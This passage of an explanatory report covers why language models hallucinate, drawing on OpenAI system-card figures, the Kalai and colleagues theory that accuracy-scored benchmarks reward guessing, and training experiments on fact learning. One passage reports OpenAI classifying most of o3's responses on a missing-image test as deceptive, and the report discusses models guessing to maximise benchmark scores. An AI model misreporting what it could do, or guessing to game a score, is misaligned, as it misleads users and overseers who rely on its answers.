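|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in ChatGPT conversations, browsing on | 12.9% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Answers with a major error, same conversations | 20.6% | 22% | 4.8% |
| Wrong claims in biographies (FActScore), browsing off | 5.6% | 24.2% | 3.7% |
| Wrong short answers (SimpleQA), browsing off | 52% | 46% | 40% |

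In ordinary conversations, o3 was about as reliable as GPT-4o, and on SimpleQA it gave fewer wrong answers. It was much less reliable than GPT-4o when it had to write long answers from memory, and not only in biographies. On the two parts of LongFact, OpenAI found that 5.9% and 7.9% of o3's claims were wrong, compared with 0.9% and 1.1% of GPT-4o's. These results can't all reflect one general tendency to hallucinate that comes with reasoning.

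The biographies also count against the simplest version of the explanation that o3 made more errors because it made more claims. FActScore's error rate is the share of claims that are wrong, so doubling the number of claims at the same quality would leave it unchanged, but o3's rate was more than four times GPT-4o's. More claims could explain this only if the additional ones were less accurate than the rest, for instance because o3 included obscure details that GPT-4o left out.

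Results with browsing give some support to the idea that small models lack knowledge. OpenAI reported that without browsing, o4-mini got 37.7% of its biographical claims wrong and o3 got 24.2% wrong. With browsing, their error rates were 5.1% and 5.7%, so access to sources removed the gap. But a model that lacks knowledge doesn't have to make errors. The very small gpt-5-thinking-nano answered only 11% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, yet its error rate in biographies without browsing was 7.8%, about a third of o3's.

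The graders introduce some uncertainty. For biographies, OpenAI used o3 to extract the claims and check them on the web, so o3 graded its own answers as well as other models'. For ChatGPT conversations, humans agreed with the automated grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI says that when they disagreed, the grader usually found more errors than the humans did. The grader alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 12.7% against 4.5%.

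The GPT-5 card's hallucination results don't include PersonQA, so they don't show whether errors fell on the test where they had risen most. SimpleQA appears in both that card and the earlier o3 and o4-mini card, but o3's hallucination rate on it changed from 51% in April to 46% in August. OpenAI notes that such comparisons use the latest version of a live model. The change in o3's rate was almost as large as the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

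### Later models and shifting tests

The decline since GPT-5 has been uneven. Aigazine reports OpenAI's figures for three successive reasoning versions. The share of claims that were wrong was 1.1% for GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2, and the share of answers with a major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. These figures don't continue the August series, in which GPT-5 had a higher share of wrong claims (4.5%) but a lower share of answers with a major error (4.8%), so OpenAI must have changed the test, the grader or the model in between.

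In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi found a similarly mixed result in that model's card, with more overconfident answers but far fewer invented tool results. OpenAI suspected that false alarms might explain the increase in overconfident answers.

In September 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model related to GPT-6 Astra, on real conversations in which users had flagged an error. It made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). Such a test can make a new model look more accurate than it is. If most of the flagged errors came from older models, the set contains questions those models got wrong, and a new model with the same overall error rate would make its errors on different questions.

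### Why the fall doesn't identify the cause

The fall in errors from o3 to gpt-5-thinking doesn't reveal what caused o3's errors, because too much changed at once. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to hallucinate less, both when browsing and when answering from memory, and rewarded it for admitting when it couldn't complete a task. OpenAI may also have changed the base model and the training data.

The results fit more than one explanation. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 54% to 55%, and wrong answers fell by six points, mostly because the model abstained more often. The much larger fall for gpt-5-thinking-mini came almost entirely from abstaining. Different rewards would produce this increase in abstention. In biographies, the error rate fell by more than four fifths. A model writing a biography can avoid an error by leaving out a doubtful detail, which would fit both a change in rewards and OpenAI's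 remark about the number of claims. Counting the claims in each model's biographies, and measuring how obscure they were, would help to separate these explanations.

Rewarding a model for admitting that it can't do a task seems to have worked best on tasks similar to those used in training. Some of gpt-5-thinking's training tasks left out something essential, such as an image the user asks about. On a test with missing images, OpenAI classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. The difference was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of unanswerable and ill-posed questions, where o3 abstained on 44% of such questions and gpt-5-thinking on only 53%. These results support the idea that rewards matter, but they don't show that o3's rewards made it guess when asked about people.

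Outsiders can't retrain o3 with only the reward changed, which would be the decisive comparison, and OpenAI's published descriptions of training help little. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in almost the same words as the o3 card did 17 months earlier. It adds that improvements in alignment ranged from the pretraining data to the grading of answers, so again several things changed at once. For the cheaper models, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* mentions only "similar methods".

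The smallest recent change between two versions was OpenAI's update of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. Its answers to OpenAI's health questions were about 12% shorter. If shorter answers contained fewer claims, and the number of errors depended on the number of claims, errors per answer should have fallen. But OpenAI changed the model's tone in the same update, so the length of the answers may have had nothing to do with the rise in errors.

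## The statistical explanation: rare facts and tests that reward guessing

OpenAI couldn't explain why o3 gave so many more wrong answers than o1, but its researchers have helped develop a general theory of why language models state falsehoods. According to this theory, pretraining leads to errors about rare facts even if the training text contains no mistakes. Some of these errors remain after post-training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which favours models that guess.

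The theory developed over three papers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved a minimum error rate in a simplified setting without prompts or abstentions. A September 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues added prompts, abstentions and the argument about tests. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It kept the preprint's main bounds but gave more weight to the tests and added an experiment with four commercial models. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

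### Using a language model as a classifier

To write only true statements, a model has to give them a higher probability than false ones that sound just as plausible. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask how well the model's probabilities would separate true statements from false ones.

The analysis starts with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones (V) and false ones (E). |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each set. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives every false statement a probability of zero. The base model's distribution is p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to the statements in E.

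The classification test, which they call "Is It Valid", works like this:

1. The tester draws half of the test statements from p, so that they are all valid, and picks the other half at random from E.
2. The classifier looks up the probability that p̂ gives each statement. It accepts the statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it.
3. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong.

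For any base model, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. If T is the set of statements the classifier accepts, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|. This is the gap between the total probability the model gives those statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

To see how the bound works, suppose the training distribution covers the birthdays of 100 people, each with a probability of 1%, and a base model has learned 80 of them. The model assigns a probability of 1% to each of those 80 true statements. It hasn't learned the other 20 birthdays, so it spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all 20 × 365 = 7,300 possible statements about them. Excluding abstentions, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones.

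Each of the 7,300 guesses has a probability of about 0.00274%, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, or 0.00275%. The classifier therefore rejects them all, including the 20 that are true. Those 20 make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The 80 accepted statements have a total probability of 80% in both distributions, so δ is zero. With |V|/|E| at about 0.3%, the model must err at least 19.7% of the time. Its actual error rate is 19.9% rather than 20%, because one guess in 365 is right.

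The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. True statements make up half the test, so a rejected true statement counts for only half its training probability. If δ is small, the model gives the rejected statements, true and false together, about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. Little of that probability can go to true statements, since there are few of them and each has at most 1/|E|, so almost all of it goes to false ones. An accepted false statement counts for 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.

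A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. If the model in the example moved the 20% probability it gives to guesses to "I don't know", it would make no errors. The training distribution never contains that sentence, so the accepted statements would have a total probability of 100% in the model and 80% in the training distribution. δ would then be 20%, and the bound would no longer require any errors. A model that only recited the 80 birthdays it had learned would avoid errors in the same way. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, a set of lecture notes on the theory, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the bound against similar extreme cases, including a model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

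### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Suppose someone multiplied the model's probability for every statement in T by a factor s and then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1. The loss would become

L(s) = L(1) + log(1 + (s − 1) × p̂(T)) − p(T) × log s

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is p̂(T) − p(T), and δ is its absolute value. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss must have a δ of zero, provided it is flexible enough to make that change. A small δ doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that gave all plausible statements the same probability would have a δ of zero and still be wrong almost every time.

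The mathematics is better developed than the direct evidence from real models. The preprint reprints OpenAI's graphs showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that their theory concerns a different kind of calibration, that of the statements a model generates. Kalai and colleagues suggest estimating δ by comparing samples of training text with samples of the model's output. This would be simple for birthdays, but the threshold 1/|E| depends on the number of plausible false statements, which nobody can count for ordinary text.

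Kalai and Vempala also conclude that writing one token at a time, a common explanation for hallucination, is not the statistical source of the errors. Any probability distribution over whole documents can be written as next-token probabilities, and the training loss is the same in both forms. They accept that writing token by token may still cause trouble for models with limited computing power.

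### Facts that follow no pattern

The general bound is useful only if one knows how badly the classifier would do. It would do well on spelling, which follows rules that a model can learn from examples. Birthdays follow no such rules. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in the autumn, but the model answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January.

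For facts like these they derive a bound from the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. They assume that each question c has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and that there is only one way to write it. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then produces a model for which

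err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N accounts for random variation in which examples the training data contain. The table shows the calculation of the bound for a singleton rate of 0.20.

| Training examples (N) | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
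|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0055 | 0.903 | below zero, so no information |
| 1 million | 0.0055 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.0055 | 0.015 | 0.18 |

With 100 million examples, a well-calibrated base model would therefore get at least 18% of its birthday statements wrong. N is the number of training examples of the relevant kind of fact, such as statements of birthdays, not the size of the whole training set. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method achieves perfect calibration with an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, or about 20% here, so a calibrated model can come close to the lower bound.

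The singleton rate matters because Alan Turing devised a method that uses it to estimate how much a sample has missed. For example, if 20% of the birth notices in a sample of old newspapers are about people who appear in no other notice, then about 20% of the next notices will probably be about people who haven't appeared yet. A calibrated model has to assign roughly the true total probability to these unseen facts. It can't know the birth dates, so nearly all of that probability goes to wrong dates.

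The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, not the number of distinct facts, although Kalai and colleagues write of a case in which "20% of birthday facts appear exactly once". If ten examples give one physicist's birthday seven times and three other people's birthdays once each, three of the four facts are singletons, but the singleton rate is 3/10. Singletons are used to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data altogether, and are not necessarily the facts the model gets wrong. A model with a perfect memory could get every singleton right and still reach the minimum error rate through its guesses about people it had never seen.

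The 20% figure is illustrative. Kalai and Vempala guess that perhaps half of all posts about what somebody ate for lunch, where and why, would appear only once. Removing duplicates from training text, a common practice, would tend to raise the rate.

### A test with films and invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, simple programs that choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements, each listing a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate, rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

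On that line, a singleton rate of 20% corresponds to about 10% false statements, half of what the theory would require from a perfectly calibrated model. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the models' miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. But it shows that the singleton rate alone doesn't predict a model's error rate.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies that gave details such as birth date, college and employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and made fewer false statements. Because the researchers set the frequencies themselves, the result supports a causal role for repetition in these models. However, the theory concerns pretraining, which the experiment did not test.

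They also tried to lower the error rate by deliberately worsening calibration. With the smallest T5 model and a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of training examples ten times each during the last third of training. The share of false statements in the biographies the model wrote fell by roughly 40%.

This result calls for caution because the same treatment increased false statements in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Those models improved, by 8 to 10%, only when the repetition came at the start of training. The theory doesn't predict this difference, since miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate but not necessarily the actual rate.

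The fall in the T5 model's false statements was also measured in biographies it wrote freely. When Miao and Kearns asked the model to complete particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same as before the repetition, while a copy trained without the repetition kept improving. They suggest that repetition makes a model favour facts it has learned with high confidence. A model can therefore make fewer false statements by writing more often about people whose facts it has learned well, which wouldn't help a user who asks about somebody else.

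*PNAS* published the study in February 2026 and lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology. The initials and affiliations match Kalai and Vempala, so the two probably reviewed a test of their own theory.

### Errors that rare facts can't explain

Models have often invented references, and the singleton explanation doesn't easily account for this. Authors want people to find their work, so a paper's title usually appears on several web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala therefore expected a low singleton rate for references and saw no statistical reason for models to invent them.

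Kalai and colleagues answer that a model may also be bad at storing or representing what the training text contains. The general bound covers this case too, because a poor model makes a poor classifier. Their example is the trigram model, an older kind that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model can't use the "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time when the two openings are equally common.

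A more recent example is counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted one D.

This makes the theory broad but hard to refute. A lower bound is compatible with any higher error rate, so only a well-calibrated base model with fewer errors than the bound would contradict it. The preprint lists poor models, faulty training text and unusual prompts as further causes, and any of these could account for errors above the bound. The theory also explains little about faithfulness errors, in which a model misstates a document it has been given. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for these, since the model could in principle check its answer against the text.

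### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages it. Accuracy scoring gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so abstaining is never the best choice.

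A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs L points, a guess earns q − L × (1 − q) on average, which is more than zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the penalty has to be

L = t/(1 − t)

This gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The preprint mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%. The *Nature* version has the correct figure. AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1.

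Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025, to find out how common accuracy scoring is. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". These included multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The exception was WildBench, in which another model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But an abstention there might score 3 or 4 for failing to help, while a "fair" answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

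The review covers a small selection of prominent tests, and abstention means little in some of them, such as IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions like avoiding commas. Scoring practices have also changed somewhat since the review. In 2026, Anthropic reported a score for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its general index.

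### Two models under different scoring rules

In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The table shows each model's score per 100 questions under different penalties, calculated from these figures.

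| Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of about 0.04 points per wrong answer would be enough to reverse the order. With a penalty of 1 point, the newer model scores far better than o4-mini but still worse than a program that never answers, because fewer than half of the newer model's answers were right.

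Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the *Nature* paper, with the newer model listed as GPT-5-mini. They asked each question once without mentioning scoring and once with the rule that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
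| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The added instruction raised GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from about 21% to 77%, although its parameters stayed the same. Most of the difference between the two models therefore came from how readily they answered rather than how many questions they could answer correctly. Assuming GPT-5-mini's other answers didn't change, only about 9% of the answers it added when told to guess were correct, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. The instruction contained both a scoring rule and direct advice to guess, so the experiment can't show whether the rule alone would have led the model to the best strategy.

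### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that every test question include the scoring rules, a practice they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams with negative marking. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, because a few hallucination tests have little influence when many other tests reward guessing.

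They tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four models, and added a simple way to reduce errors. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The wrong-answer shares are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with agreement check | Wrong, with agreement check |
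|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | ≈28% | 61% | ≈9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | ≈44% | 42% | ≈14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | ≈47% | 36% | ≈15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | ≈30% | 34% | ≈20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a 1-point penalty and the scoring applied it, all four models scored higher with the check than without. GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

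The check also helped slightly when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, but only because the researchers changed the procedure. Abstaining was pointless under that rule, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The finding that open rubrics favour the check at every penalty therefore combines results from two different methods.

Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. In all cases but one, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but still not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check and would have scored higher by never answering.

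### Do the tests cause the guessing?

These experiments changed the prompts given to finished models, but the claim about incentives is that accuracy scores influence how developers train and select models, and that this makes the models guess.

Shi and colleagues showed in a training experiment that rewards can produce or suppress guessing, which supports part of this claim. But they rewarded abstention only on unanswerable questions, while Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss questions that have an answer the model doesn't know.

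The evidence that public benchmarks shape those rewards is weaker. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as an example of a developer using accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, and Gemini 3 Pro did guess very often on AA-Omniscience. But OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, guessed much less than Gemini 3 Pro. Developers can evidently reduce guessing while most benchmarks still reward it. OpenAI also concedes in the post on its website that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

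A developer could use a single training run to test how scoring affects how often a model answers wrongly. The developer would pick two saved versions of the model, one with the highest accuracy on a set of benchmarks and one with the highest score after penalties for wrong answers. If the version chosen for accuracy gave more wrong answers on new questions, the choice of score would have caused the difference. Repeating this over several runs would show how large the effect usually is.

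### Is hallucination inevitable?

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, although Xu and colleagues' 2024 proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs seems to rule this out. The counterexample is a program that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never states a falsehood. A model that may abstain can also avoid errors on problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a strong code.

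The disagreement over whether hallucination is inevitable depends largely on what counts as success. A model that must answer every possible question will get some wrong, but one that may abstain can avoid error by answering fewer questions. Kalai and Vempala's result in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" applies only to calibrated models, and they warn readers not to conclude from it that hallucination is inevitable.

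The counterexample shows that avoiding hallucination is possible, but not that a useful general chatbot could do it. The preprint cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A chatbot for open-ended writing has to go beyond its training data, so its developers may have to accept some errors or a narrower range of answers.

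### Would users accept more abstention?

People who ask a chatbot a question usually want an answer, and a chatbot that often replies "I don't know" could lose them to a competitor. GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of SimpleQA's questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. These are difficult questions, so the figure would be lower in ordinary use, but some users might still prefer a model that answers more often.

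If so, changing the benchmarks wouldn't remove the incentive to guess, because developers would still have a commercial reason to reward definite answers. Kalai and colleagues partly address this by arguing that the right threshold depends on the stakes. A wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They also admit that users rarely say how certain they want an answer to be. A model would have to infer this from the question, and an open rubric doesn't test whether it can. Their experiments also don't measure what users prefer.

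### A rate, not a particular error

The singleton bound applies to a base model's answers to a whole class of questions. It doesn't give a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot, since post-training can increase δ by teaching the model to abstain. It also doesn't identify which questions a model will get wrong.

Suppose the birthday of a hypothetical chemist, Ilse Varga, appears exactly once in the training text. It counts as a singleton, but the model may have memorised it and answer correctly. If the model answers 17 September instead, the bound doesn't explain why it chose that date rather than one of the other 363 wrong ones. The theory treats each person's correct date as a random draw unrelated to anyone else's. If the model chose 17 September because a violinist with the same surname was born on that day, the explanation depends on a connection between two facts, which this part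 of the theory excludes by assumption.

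## Training experiments: how models learn facts and begin to invent them

Researchers have trained models on facts they selected or wrote themselves to find out how a model learns one fact and invents another. The singleton bound doesn't describe this process.

Training experiments give stronger evidence about causes than tests of finished models. When a commercial chatbot gets a birthday wrong, outsiders can't tell whether the date was missing from its training data, appeared there once, or was learned and later lost. Researchers who control the training data know which facts it contains and how often each appears. They can train a second model with only the data changed, and they can save checkpoints, copies of the model at successive stages of training, to see when errors begin. But training is expensive, so most of these models are small, and many of the facts are artificial.

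### Biographies of invented people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of fictional people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. A program picks the attributes at random, so a model can't infer one from another.

Each attribute has 25 possible wordings, such as "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics." For each person, the researchers train the model on 20 wordings and keep the other five for testing. A model that completes an unseen wording correctly must have learned the fact and not just the sentence.

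The standard model had 44 million parameters and learned facts about 64,000 people from about 32 biographies per person (this report's calculation). Zucchet and colleagues also tried models with 163 million and 400 million parameters, and populations of 4,000 to 256,000.

They measured knowledge by the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct value. There are 200 universities, all equally likely. A model that has learned only this assigns each university a probability of 0.5%, for a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. An average loss below 5.3 means the model has learned something about particular people.

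### A plateau before the first facts

The models learned in three phases. They first quickly learned which values can complete each kind of phrase, for instance that a university follows "received their education in". Their loss then stayed for a long time at the level expected of a model that knows nothing about the individual people. After this plateau, they began to learn which person went with which university. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and the same phases appeared in the larger models.

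During the plateau, the models developed a mechanism for recalling facts about a person. Earlier research had described this mechanism in language models. An early attention layer combines the parts of a name. Feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, then supply facts linked to that name, and a late attention layer passes on the fact the sentence calls for. Throughout the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues' models attended increasingly to the name when they had to supply the attribute.

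To test whether this mattered, they trained a new model from the same starting parameters but replaced its attention patterns with those from a checkpoint of the first model. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. It learned more slowly than with untrained patterns when they came from the first 500 or 1,000 steps, probably because those early patterns focused on the type of attribute rather than the name. Since only the attention patterns differed, they must have caused the change in learning speed. The evidence that these patterns form the particular lookup circuit is weaker, because it comes from observing where attention goes.

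When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned facts about the rarer people more slowly. Training first on a subset of people and then on everyone largely avoided this trade-off. With 128,000 people, the best such schedule reached 94.9% accuracy.

### Confidence about people the model has never seen

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. A well-calibrated model would still give each university a probability of 0.5%. Instead, the loss for these people rose above the no-knowledge level shortly after the plateau, as the model was learning facts about the people it had seen.

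A loss above that level is a sign of misplaced confidence. If a model gave a 90% probability to one randomly chosen university and spread the other 10% over the rest, its average loss would be about 7.6 instead of 5.3.

The model became confident in wrong answers at the same time as it gained knowledge. It made errors before then too, since a model that picks among 200 universities at random is wrong 199 times in 200.

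The timing alone doesn't show that learning about some people causes confidence about others. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar name may resemble stored names closely enough that the model retrieves facts about those people, but they did not test this and call their work on hallucination preliminary. The models were less confident about unseen people than about seen ones, so a detector could catch some of the errors. The biographies always state a value, so the models had no examples of abstention to learn from.

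### What new people do to old facts

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the 64,000-person model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

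Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen did no such damage, so the damage came from training on new people rather than from fine-tuning itself. In one run, a model had learned the facts about 8,000 frequently seen people well but got only about half the facts right for 120,000 rarer ones. Further training on the rarer people raised the model's accuracy on them to nearly 70% without a rapid loss elsewhere.

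The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so Zucchet and colleagues turned to the feed-forward layers. They trained a tiny network with no attention to match 8,192 random keys with values, then taught it new pairs. The network lost old pairs much as the language model had lost old facts. This shows that such a network can forget in this way without any change in attention, but not that the feed-forward layers alone caused the forgetting in the language model.

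### Known and unknown facts

A year earlier, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues had studied the same problem with real facts and PaLM 2-S, a general-purpose Google model. They first had to find out what the base model knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they recorded one answer at temperature zero and 16 random ones at 0.5, then sorted the facts into four groups:

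- **HighlyKnown:** the temperature-zero answer was always right.
- **MaybeKnown:** it was sometimes right.
- **WeaklyKnown:** it was never right, but at least one random answer was.
- **Unknown:** none of the 170 answers was right.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions each, varying the share of facts the model didn't already know. The test questions were about other people and places, so fine-tuning never supplied the answers.

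The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When they performed best, usually after five to ten passes through the data, they had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference at that stage. After 50 passes the models had learned all the examples, and those trained on unknown facts performed clearly worse. Models trained on the same data without the unknown facts stayed close to their best performance, so long training alone did not cause the decline.

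The table shows accuracy for models fine-tuned on a single group of facts, at their best point and after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

The model trained only on unknown facts got 44% of the questions wrong that the base model had always answered correctly. The best facts to train on were those that the base model sometimes got right, rather than the most familiar ones.

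Across all mixtures, accuracy followed a nearly straight line:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. When half the facts in the set are unknown, a model that learns them all is therefore about four percentage points less accurate than one that learns only the known half.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". After 50 passes through a training set in which half the questions were unknown, the model trained on the original answers got 39% of the test questions right and 61% wrong. The model trained with the "I don't know" answers got about 34% right and 21% wrong, and declined to answer 44% (calculated from the published figures).

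### Lost facts or a habit of guessing?

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model learns to answer without a basis in its knowledge, because the damage spread to kinds of question missing from the fine-tuning data. But their measure counts every wrong answer to a question the base model could answer, so it doesn't distinguish a model that has learned to guess from one that has forgotten the fact.

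In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned 8,000 unknown facts. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 96%.

One study compared three explanations for why learning new facts makes a model get old ones wrong: the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows, it runs out of room for facts, or new facts interfere with similar old ones. The study tested these by teaching models invented facts about places with either realistic names or random codes for names. After learning that a fictional city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made errors about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same fact about "Loc_fcfb42" had no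 such effect, and even a million facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting. With realistic names, forgetting increased sharply with the number of facts.

This is strong evidence against a simple lack of room, but weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because a habit learned from questions about codes might not carry over to questions about ordinary names. Such a habit also wouldn't by itself explain why a model loses an answer it used to give reliably.

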